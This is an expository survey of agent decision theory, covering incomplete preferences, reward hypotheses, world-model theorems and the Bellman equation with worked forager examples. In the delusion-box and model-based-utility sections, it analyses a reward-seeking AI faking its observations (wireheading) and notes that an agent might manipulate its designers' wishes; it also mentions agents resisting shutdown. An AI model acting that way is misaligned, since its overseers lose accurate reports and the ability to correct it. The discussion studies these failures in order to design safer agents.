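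Such agents are also vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the agent can take the egg plus a dollar, or move on and choose between the album and the egg alone. It doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, so it may move on. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then take the egg, which leaves it a dollar worse off than if it had taken the first offer.

The agent may lose the dollar, but its preferences never force it to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Having passed up the egg plus a dollar, the agent takes the album, which it ranks no lower than the egg alone. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. If the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences, the policy also never makes it act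 against a preference.

John Wentworth and David Lorell take the other side in *Why Not Subagents?*. Two people, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance that John will sometimes allow the first switch and David will sometimes allow the second. If they set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both of them want. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and so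 to become a utility maximiser.

Their example is convincing for a system that compares each offer only with what it already has. They admit it is odd for John and David to be short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing contracts. The contract might also cost more than it gains, or fail because the two expect different offers.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen answers them by proving that an agent that plans can keep the gaps in its preferences without pursuing dominated strategies, even when it is uncertain about what will happen, if it follows a choice rule similar to Thornley's. Under this rule, the agent considers the plans that look acceptable now and avoids any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point.

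The rule leaves the agent's preferences incomplete, even though an agent that turned down the egg plus a dollar will reliably choose the album. If it met the same choice without the earlier offer, it could take either. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will eat, but it could just as well have set off for the water.

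Thornley and Petersen seem to be right that completeness is optional, at least for an agent that can plan and remember the options it has passed up. This matters partly because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to design AI agents that don't resist being shut down. Their agents still have something like utility. Petersen represents an agent by a set of probability and desirability functions, so it still has information about what is better than what, though not all of that information fits on one scale.

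### When is a goal a sum of rewards?

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The theorem is only about the agent's choices, so a utility function that we fit to the choices of a person or a language model describes those choices but need not be something the person or model uses to make them.

In one sense, we can always describe a system as maximising a reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that any fixed policy that looks only at the present state maximises a reward of +1 for doing what the policy does and −1 for doing anything else. This is true of the forager with a two-row table, but also of a forager that walks in circles until it starves. The reward function only restates the policy, so it does not explain the behaviour.

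Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is more ambitious. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling and colleagues set out exactly what has to be true for this to work. The four axioms guarantee a utility for each whole history, and we could pay the agent at each step for the change in that utility. But the size of the payment might depend on everything that had happened since the beginning. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the latest step, and this requires a fifth axiom. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures must shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If preferences satisfy all five axioms, and only then, there is a reward r and a discount γ such that

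u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

The forager's utilities fit this pattern, with γ always equal to 0.9. They wouldn't fit it if the forager enjoyed the orchard more after a hungry day than after a full one.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by a Markov reward function. In a version of one of their examples, an agent walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red lever and a green lever. Its task is to always pull one colour in the first room and the other colour in the second, and either arrangement is acceptable. There are two good policies (red–green and green–red) and two bad ones (red–red and green–green). Each pair of policies uses every lever once, so whatever rewards we attach to the levers, the two good policies have the same combined value as the two bad ones. The good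 policies therefore can't both be better than both bad ones.

This kind of failure is often easy to repair. If the state includes the colour of the last lever, the designer can reward a change of colour. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a finite environment or determine that none exists. They sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no reward could capture. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for a *built-in* utility, because a designer or evolution has to set it before the agent's exact environment is known.

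Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that when an agent has several objectives, one reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those objectives. Suppose an agent scores each policy by its expected amount of food or water, whichever is smaller. One policy brings 10 food and no water, and another brings 10 water and no food, so both score 0. Tossing a coin between them brings 5 of each on average and scores 5. No utility function can rank a gamble above both of its prizes, because the gamble's expected utility is an average of the prizes' utilities. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, since the preference violates the independence axiom.

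Skalse and Abate find the same problem with strict priorities, such as "safety first, then speed", and with instructions about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to the start. They require the reward to rank every policy correctly, not just the best one. This standard is demanding, but they choose it because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters. If a reward only had to make one given policy optimal, the +1 and −1 trick would be enough.

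Whether these cases refute the reward hypothesis depends on whether we accept the axioms as requirements on rational goals. Bowling and colleagues say only that the hypothesis holds for preferences that satisfy the axioms. Someone who accepts the requirement can dismiss other goals as confused. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leans the other way. It points out that a single reward rules out goals that are incomparable or share no common measure, and recommends that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals. Priorities and hard limits are so common in engineering that it seems strange to say they aren't really goals. A single reward is a convenient way to express many goals, but an agent can have a usable purpose that can't be expressed that way.

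### Does active inference do without utility?

*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes behaviour without a reward or a utility function. The agent's model of what it will observe includes a preferred distribution p, which gives high probability to the observations the agent "expects" in the sense of wanting them. A healthy animal expects to be fed and warm, and it acts to make that come true. Abel and colleagues mention related work that defines tasks by the distance to a target distribution.

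The agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*, which we can write as

G = expected value of −ln p(observation) − expected information gain

The first term looks very much like utility. A designer with a utility function U can set p proportional to e^U, so that ln p equals U plus a constant. If G consisted only of this term, minimising it would be the same as maximising expected utility.

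The information term can make an agent prefer a gamble to either of its prizes, as in the coin toss between food and water. Suppose the preferred distribution gives 0.8 to a full plate and 0.2 to an empty one. A certain full plate has G = −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and a certain empty plate has G = 1.61, with nothing to learn in either case. A gamble with an 80% chance of a full plate scores 0.50 on the first term, but looking at the plate yields 0.50 of information, which is subtracted to give G = 0. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to either certain plate, and no utility function over plates can reproduce that choice. A utility function that also scored the agent's beliefs could, but that would be a rather different theory.

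So active inference partly renames utility and partly adds to it, but the regress argument still applies. An animal in a famine has good reason to predict that it will go hungry, yet it still looks for food, so the 0.8 must be a target rather than an ordinary forecast. Evolution or a designer has to supply that target, just as they would have to supply a utility function.

### Scoring the world or scoring the inputs

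Giving an agent a utility function isn't enough if the agent can score highly without doing what its designer wanted. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent has a *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and can change any observation into any other. If the agent's utility depends on its observations, the agent can set the box to show whatever scores highest and ignore the world.

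Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent would use the box. Suppose the agent can earn an average reward of 0.8 honestly and 1 with the box, but isn't sure that the box exists. If P is the probability that it does, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), even assuming a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds about 0.83, and by exploring, the agent can become almost certain that the box exists. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs. He also compares the box to the *wireheading* experiments of the 1950s, in which rats neglected to eat so that they could keep stimulating their brains' pleasure centres.

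Hibbard's solution is to define utility over the state of the world according to the agent's model. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations, h, to find the model q that best explains them. It then scores the states z that the world may have gone through according to that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness matters to him. A device that showed him pictures of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know where the pictures came from. Similarly, a forager that scores its model's estimate of the fruit in the orchard would gain nothing by rubbing fruit on its nose, while one that scores smells could satisfy itself that way.

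The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, when there is no variable for fruit to refer to. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions and images, which it matches to structures in the model as it learns. He accepts that the match may fail and that the method won't work in arbitrary environments. The agent could also match a specification to the wrong structure. If the forager matches its description of fruit to "things that smell sweet", the fruit on its nose counts again. Hibbard supports his proposal with two simple examples and doesn't offer a general proof that such agents avoid self-delusion. He does prove that, under some common assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their own utility functions.

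Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, suggests hiding the utility function from the agent instead. His agent can use a black box to score a state but can't look inside it, and is penalized for learning anything about the hidden function. Designers who saw the agent misbehave would correct it, and their correction would reveal something about the function. Garcia argues that the agent would therefore try to do what its designers want, whatever the function is. The argument works only if the penalty outweighs everything the agent could gain by misbehaving, and Garcia admits that the agent might do better by changing what its designers want. He reports no experiments. His agent also needs a good model of its designers, just as Hibbard's needs a good model of the world, so both proposals make the utility function depend on how well the agent models its environment.

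## Does a competent agent have to model its environment?

Hibbard's agent and Garcia's both need a good model of something outside themselves. The two-square vacuum cleaner and the forager with a two-row table store no model, yet both can do their jobs perfectly. Theorists have nevertheless published several proofs since 1970 that competent agents must model their environments. These proofs use "model" in different senses, and only some of the proofs are hard to reconcile with the forager's table.

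Researchers still use the term "world model" loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can refer to predictors of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators, among other things. To be useful for planning, a model has to include something like the forager's transition probabilities.

### Is every good regulator a model?

The oldest proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it is a successful and efficient regulator.

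In their set-up, an event s in the system and a response r from the regulator together determine an outcome z. A regulator is successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. For example, the entropy is zero if a greenhouse controller always keeps the temperature at 20 °C by heating in cold weather, doing nothing in mild weather and cooling in hot weather.

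The proof concerns a regulator's responses to a single event. Suppose it responds to cold weather sometimes in one way and sometimes in another, and the two responses lead to different temperatures. Shifting some probability from one response to the other would make the outcomes more uneven, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one and drop the rest without changing the outcome. This leaves a mapping from each event to exactly one response, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system. They accept that some optimal regulators aren't models, such as a controller that switches at random between two equally good heaters, but regard these as needlessly complex.

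A mapping from events to responses is just a policy. By this definition, the forager's two-row table and a thermostat's wiring are both models. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has ever seen on a maths paper. The mapping can even give the same response to every event, in which case it contains no information about the system. Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since a controller that kills every plant by always holding the temperature at 60 °C has an entropy of zero.

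Wentworth's 2021 post repairs the theorem in stages. He changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility and lets it see only some evidence about the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the version with imperfect knowledge his "Little Less Silly" theorem. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same probabilities for the system's states, the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It therefore acts as if it had worked out the probabilities, though a lookup table from evidence to responses would behave the same way.

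The last stage of the repair rules out the simple table by withholding the regulator's goal until after it has recorded its observations. Suppose a night worker at the greenhouse studies the weather reports and leaves a note for the morning worker, who then finds out which crop has arrived and sets the heating. If only one crop were possible, the night worker could just write "heat". But if the crops vary so much that any difference in the weather probabilities would change the best setting for at least one of them, the note has to preserve all of those probabilities. The note is then a model in the ordinary sense, and the regulator needs it because it has many possible goals.

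Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that many systems built in artificial life research do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This model is an as-if description that the observer supplies.

### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

The *internal model principle*, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s, is a more demanding result from engineering. It applies to linear systems in which a controller has to bring an error to zero despite a disturbance, and keep doing so if the system's properties change slightly. They showed that such a controller must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

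Suppose a robot arm needs to push up with 20 newtons to hold a bucket at a set height. A simple controller pushes with 10 newtons for each centimetre that the arm sags. The arm comes to rest 2 cm too low, because only a 2 cm sag produces enough push. Doubling the push per centimetre reduces the sag to 1 cm, but no finite increase removes it.

The usual solution is an *integrator*, which adds up the sag over time and pushes in proportion to the total. While there is any sag, the total keeps changing, so the arm can come to rest only when the sag is zero. The stored total then produces a push of exactly 20 newtons.

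The integrator can do this because it keeps pushing steadily when its input is zero. The simple controller responds only to error, so it stops pushing once the arm is level, and the arm sinks again. Any controller that holds the arm level has to generate the push itself, which it can do only if its workings match the disturbance. If the load rose and fell in a regular rhythm, the controller would need an oscillator with the same rhythm. An engineer could instead program a fixed push of 20 newtons, but this would fail as soon as someone added a handful of sand to the bucket.

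Unlike most of these results, this principle is about what is inside the controller. An engineer can find the integrator and remove it, and the sag will come back. But the only assumption built into the integrator is that the load is constant. It contains no description of the arm or the room. A system that can tolerate a small error doesn't need even that assumption.

### Adapting when the world changes

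Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep doing well when its environment changes. A *causal model* describes which things influence which, so it predicts what would happen if somebody intervened. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. An agent that carries an umbrella whenever the barometer is low will do well until somebody tampers with the barometer.

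Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose performance stays within a fixed amount of the best possible across a large set of changes to the environment. This limit is called a *regret bound*. They prove that any such agent has learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal.

The proof gradually changes the environment and uses the point at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1 and getting wet lowers it by 4, so carrying the umbrella is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 0.25. We replace the natural weather with guaranteed sunshine on a fraction q of days and let the agent adapt. If it stops carrying the umbrella when q reaches 0.5, then half the natural chance of rain must equal 0.25, so the natural chance is 0.5. Other changes, such as setting the barometer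 by hand, reveal which variables affect which.

The theorem covers only the variables that affect the agent's utility. Its main version also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect those variables, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. That version doesn't cover the forager, whose moves determine where it will be tomorrow. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with a large set of changes. An agent that copes with only a few common ones may need only a rule of thumb.

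### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities stay fixed and that every state can eventually lead to every other. The agent sees the state and doesn't act at random.

A goal in this set-up is either a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the ridge eventually, then be in the orchard at the next step", or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

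The proof gives the agent pairs of bets. Say we want to know the forager's chance of reaching the orchard when it goes on from the ridge. Starting in the meadow, the forager may choose either of these:

- stay in the meadow at first, then go on from the ridge ten times in all and reach the orchard at most k times;
- climb at first, then go on from the ridge ten times in all and reach the orchard more than k times.

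The forager's first move shows which bet it has taken. If the true chance is 0.5, "at most 4 out of 10" has a probability of 38% and "more than 4" has 62%, so an optimal forager climbs. At k = 5 the two probabilities swap, so it stays. An observer who sees the switch at 5 can infer that the chance is roughly 0.5. If the true chance were 0.3, the switch would come at 3. By repeating this for every transition, the observer can reconstruct the whole model without looking inside the agent.

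An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. One with a failure rate of 40% could take the worse bet at k = 4, because 38% is just over three-fifths of 62%. The general error bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate. Ten tries make a goal of depth 21, since each try has two subgoals and the first move adds one more. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.18. A thousand tries reduce it to 0.018.

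The bound is loose for rare events. If the ridge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal rockfall, then even with a thousand tries and the same failure rate, the permitted error is about 0.0011, so the agent could treat the rockfall as impossible and still meet the standard. The theorem therefore allows an agent to be ignorant of rare, fatal events, which may be the most important ones to know about.

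For a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method can recover the chances from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much. If the forager is on the ridge and wants to be in the orchard tomorrow, it should go on whether the chance of getting there is 0.1 or 0.9, because turning back has no chance at all. If it wants to be in the meadow, it should turn back in both cases. Its choices are the same for every chance above zero. The longer bets work because they compare the chance with many thresholds.

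The theorem is about the real environment, unlike the theorems that fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that one could fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. But they also say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. A huge table with an answer for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, even though no part of it is a model. The forager's two-row table isn't a counterexample, because it serves only one goal.

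The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent's training increased from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error of the recovered probabilities for the deepest goals fell from 0.155 to 0.031. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the agents were model-based, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model already known to exist. It doesn't test whether a capable agent trained without a model would acquire one.

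Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right in the sense that a general agent has to learn how its environment works. But the theorem doesn't show that engineers have to build a separate model, since it applies equally to agents that learn this information some other way.

### Extensions and limits from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between each pair of bets by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

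Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most 5 out of 10" covers 638 different sequences of hits and misses, while his goals offer a choice between only two. For example, the forager could bet on reaching the orchard in one try or on missing it several times in a row. If the true chance is 0.3, it prefers three misses (34%) to one hit (30%), but prefers one hit to four misses (24%). Those two choices alone show that the chance is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

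His result for hidden states holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that these goals have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to complete the required tries. Only its first move needs thought, because that move commits it to one of the bets, and choosing well requires knowing the probability. It might then achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. We can therefore conclude little from this extension about robots that have to find their way around in a reasonable time.

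Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They prove that if a memoryless agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough that the agent exceeds that rate. Small errors compound. If an agent is 1% less likely than an optimal one to succeed at a step, and must repeat that step 100 times, it has only 37% of the optimal agent's chance of success. The 2025 theorem still holds for a fixed depth, but one can't extract an ever more accurate model from an imperfect memoryless agent by assuming that it handles ever deeper goals equally well.

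Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For a transition that passes, with n tries and δ below 0.5, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so a longer test can't make up for an unreliable agent. The algorithm also takes a reference value for the true probability as input, so an engineer could use it to check an agent's knowledge of a step the engineer already understands, but not to certify the agent's knowledge of an unfamiliar one.

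This local version is probably closer to how real agents work. An agent that shops online needs to predict what the login and checkout buttons do, but it can be completely wrong about the rest of the website and still buy the right shoes.

### Robots without a central model

The best-known opponent of internal models is Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s. He controlled them with layers of simple behaviours instead of a central model and a planner. One layer moved the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to action fairly directly, and a higher layer could override a lower one.

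In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can see a chair doesn't need to remember where the chair is, so it has no stored location to update when someone moves it. This argument is strong for what the robot can currently see but weaker for consequences. A robot can see the edge of a staircase, but it can't see what would happen if it drove over. Either the robot has learned that, or Brooks knew it and built the right reaction into a layer of the robot's control system.

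His robots refute the claim that acting sensibly in a changing world always requires a central model. But they don't conflict with the 2024 and 2025 theorems, because nobody could give them an arbitrary new sequence of goals and expect near-optimal results.

### Learning to act without storing probabilities

Brooks designed his behaviours by hand, but an agent can also learn the best behaviour without a model. *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, stores one number Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The number estimates the total discounted utility from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent updates it:

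Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ U(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the observed next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far to move the current estimate towards the new one. The transition probabilities don't appear in the formula. Likely outcomes occur more often, so they update the estimate more often.

Suppose the forager starts with every Q at 0, uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and is lucky enough to reach the orchard on each of its first three trips:

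| After trip | Meadow, climb | Ridge, go on | Orchard, go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 5.23 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.35 | 7.95 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 4.75 | 9.84 |

The food in the orchard affects the orchard's number on the first trip, the ridge's number on the second and the meadow's number on the third. If the forager keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the numbers converge to the correct values. The forager can then act optimally by picking the action with the highest number in each state.

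Q values reflect what the environment's probabilities imply for one goal, but the probabilities usually can't be recovered from them. In this small world, anyone who knew the utilities, the discount factor and the final Q values could calculate the chance of reaching the orchard, because going on from the ridge has only two possible results. With five possible results, there would be four unknown probabilities and only one number to calculate them from.

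This makes the agent slow to adapt when something changes. If a frost kills the orchard, the ridge still has its old high value, and the forager has to make further disappointing trips before the meadow's value reflects the loss. An agent with a model could recalculate every value after learning about the frost once. A change in the odds on the ridge causes the same problem.

A change of goal is just as hard for a model-free agent to handle. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commuter who buys coffee on the way to work. One route has length 4 and passes a café that scores 3 for coffee and 5 for food. If the commuter gives distance a weight of −1.5, coffee 1 and food 0, the route is worth −6 + 3 = −3. On a hungry day, food also gets a weight of 1, and the route is worth 2. A model-free commuter that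 stored only the −3 can't work out the new value.

Barreto and colleagues propose storing the 4, the 3 and the 5 separately, as *successor features*. The agent can then revalue any route it knows when its preferences change, and can sometimes join parts of known routes into a better one. In a grid test, an agent that had learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for food could immediately seek coffee while avoiding food reasonably well, although it had never practised avoiding anything. A Q-learning agent started badly on that task but eventually did better.

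Successor features are a partial model that helps with only some changes. If the council closes a road, the stored lengths are wrong for any route that used it, and the agent can't work out the new lengths because it hasn't stored how the streets connect. It also can't use a link between two cafés if none of its known routes includes that link.

### How much of the world matters?

Even an agent with a model doesn't need to represent every difference between situations. In *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, Brodu (2011) works out which differences a utility function makes irrelevant. He first groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. If yesterday's clouds make no difference to any forecast, for example, a predictor doesn't need to store them. He then merges groups that lead to the same best decision with the same expected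 utility, and calls the results *decisional states*.

His example is a person deciding whether to leave equipment outdoors. Leaving it out gains 1 in sunshine and loses 2 in rain. Keeping it in loses 1 in sunshine, as a missed opportunity, and loses nothing in rain. If the chance of rain is q, leaving it out is worth 1 − 3q on average and keeping it in is worth q − 1, so the person should leave it out when q is below one half.

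If snow does the same damage as rain, a forecast of 20% rain and 10% snow leads to the same decision and the same expected utility as one of 10% rain and 20% snow, so both forecasts belong to one decisional state. Someone who only wants to know what to do, and not how well it will turn out, can merge more forecasts. A 10% and a 40% chance of rain both mean leaving the equipment out, although the expected utilities are 0.7 and −0.2.

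Brodu assumes that the decision doesn't affect the system, which is reasonable for weather but not for most agents. Two places with the same food today may lead the forager to different places tomorrow, so it can treat them as the same only if they also lead to equally good futures. A rough estimate of the odds on the ridge could still be enough, because the exact number matters only if it might change the decision to climb.

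Merging also makes the model depend on the agent's present utility. If the person with the equipment takes a job clearing snow, they need to distinguish rain from snow, which the merged model can't do. This is why the results for one goal and for many goals differ so much. An agent with a single fixed goal can discard everything except the best action in each situation. As the possible goals multiply, more distinctions affect some choice, until the agent has to keep nearly everything that helps predict the future.

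| Result | When it applies | What the agent "must contain" |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The simplest regulator with the lowest entropy | A policy, which is a model only as an as-if description |
| Virgo and colleagues | Any successful regulator | A model as an as-if description |
| Wentworth's last repair | Memory stored before a varied goal is known | Required information about the system's state |
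| Francis and Wonham | Exact, robust control of a linear system | A mechanism that copies the disturbance's pattern |
| Richens and Everitt | Good decisions under many changes to the environment | Required information about causes |
| Richens and colleagues | Competence at many goals with several steps | Required information about transitions |
| Q-learning | One fixed goal and enough experience | Action values, with no stored transition model |

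An agent that has to handle many long tasks without practising each one first can't do well unless accurate information about its environment somehow shapes its choices. But none of these results shows that a generally capable agent needs a separate, identifiable world model. The internal model principle comes closest to requiring a mechanism, and an integrator is enough to satisfy it.

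## How does a system turn intrinsic value into strategic value?

To decide whether to climb the ridge, the forager needs the strategic value, V, of the places each choice leads to, because knowing the odds on the ridge isn't enough.

### The Bellman equation

V is an endless sum of discounted utilities, but there is no need to add up the whole sum. In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to replace it with a relation between one step and the next. Take γ out of every term after the first:

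V(s₀) = expected value of U(s₀) + γ[U(s₁) + γU(s₂) + …]

The part in brackets is the total utility counted from tomorrow, so its expected value is the V of tomorrow's state. For a fixed policy, this gives

V(s) = U(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

A place is worth what it provides today, plus the discounted average worth of wherever the forager will be tomorrow. If the forager can choose its action a, and always chooses the best one, the equation becomes

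V(s) = U(s) + γ × maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

People call both versions the *Bellman equation*. Each place's value depends on the values of other places, so the forager's three places give three equations with three unknowns. These have exactly one solution as long as γ is below 1. Once a system has that solution, it can choose well by looking one step ahead, because V already accounts for everything after that. Barto and colleagues say that evaluation functions make it possible to assess long-term consequences locally in time.

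Werbos writes the fixed-policy version as a series. Let U be a column of utilities and M a table of transition probabilities, with one row for each place the forager might be today. Multiplying M by U gives the utility to expect tomorrow, multiplying by M again gives the utility to expect the day after, and so on:

V = U + γMU + γ²M²U + γ³M³U + …

Werbos leaves out γ for simplicity, but the forager needs it because its days never end. If it always climbs from the meadow and always goes on from the ridge, its expected utilities are:

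| Starting from | Today | Tomorrow | In 2 days | In 3 days | In 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Ridge | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Orchard | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

After discounting, the meadow's row begins 1 + 0 + 4.46 + 0.36 + 1.80. The terms after the first sum to γM times the whole series, so V = U + γMV, which is the Bellman equation again.

### Is the climb worth it?

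We can solve the forager's equations by starting with the guess V = U and improving it. In each round, called a *sweep*, we use the Bellman equation to recalculate the value of every place from the previous values. This method is called *value iteration*.

| | Meadow | Ridge | Orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (V = U) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 sweep | 1.9 | 4.95 | 10.9 |
| After 2 sweeps | 5.455 | 5.76 | 11.71 |
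| Solution | 21.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

In the first sweep, the ridge's value becomes 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.95 because it can lead to the orchard. The meadow's value becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because the calculation still uses the ridge's old value of 0, which makes staying look better than climbing. In the second sweep, the ridge's new value makes climbing the better choice, so the meadow's value becomes 1 + 0.9 × 4.95 = 5.455.

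So the climb is worth making, and the ridge is worth more than the meadow even though it has no food. A forager that always stays in the meadow gets 1 a day forever, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The meadow is worth 21.9, so more than half of its value comes from the option of leaving it.

The values take about 50 sweeps to get within 0.1 of the solution, but they already lead to the right decisions after one sweep. A system that only has to choose well can often stop long before its values are accurate.

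The answer depends on the odds. If p is the chance of reaching the orchard from the ridge, a forager that always climbs and goes on gets

V(meadow) = (1 + 8.1p) / (0.19 + 0.081p)

This falls below 10 when p is less than about 0.123, and the forager should then stay in the meadow. If p drops to 0.1 and the forager keeps climbing out of habit, it gets about 9.1 instead of 10. But a forager already on the ridge no longer has to make the climb, so it should still go on, which is worth 9.8, compared with 9 for turning back.

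The best action also depends on how much the forager discounts future utility. With the original odds, climbing is best for any γ above about 0.22. A forager with a lower γ should stay where it is, even though its utilities and model are unchanged.

U and V can differ even more. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a gambler bets on coin flips until they reach $100 or go broke. Reaching $100 scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so V is the chance of reaching $100. Having $25, $50 or $75 therefore has a U of 0, but if the gambler has a 40% chance of winning each flip and bets as well as possible, V is 0.16, 0.40 or 0.64 respectively.

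### When there are too many states to sweep

Solving the Bellman equation exactly in this way is a form of *dynamic programming*. It is efficient compared with trying every policy. A forager with 100 places and two actions in each would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. Dynamic programming finds the best one in time that grows only polynomially with the number of places and actions. Sutton and Barto write that it can handle millions of states in practice.

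But the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, which Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". Ten features with ten possible values each already make ten billion states. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states. Sutton and Barto say that a single sweep through them at a million states per second would take over a thousand years, but it would actually take about three million years.

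Systems usually calculate an approximate V from a description of the state instead of storing a value for each state. Chess programs did this long before anyone trained them by reinforcement learning. In *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas describes a typical position evaluator, which adds up weighted features such as material, mobility and king safety. The program then moves to the position with the best score. If a neural network replaces the formula, its connection strengths serve as the weights.

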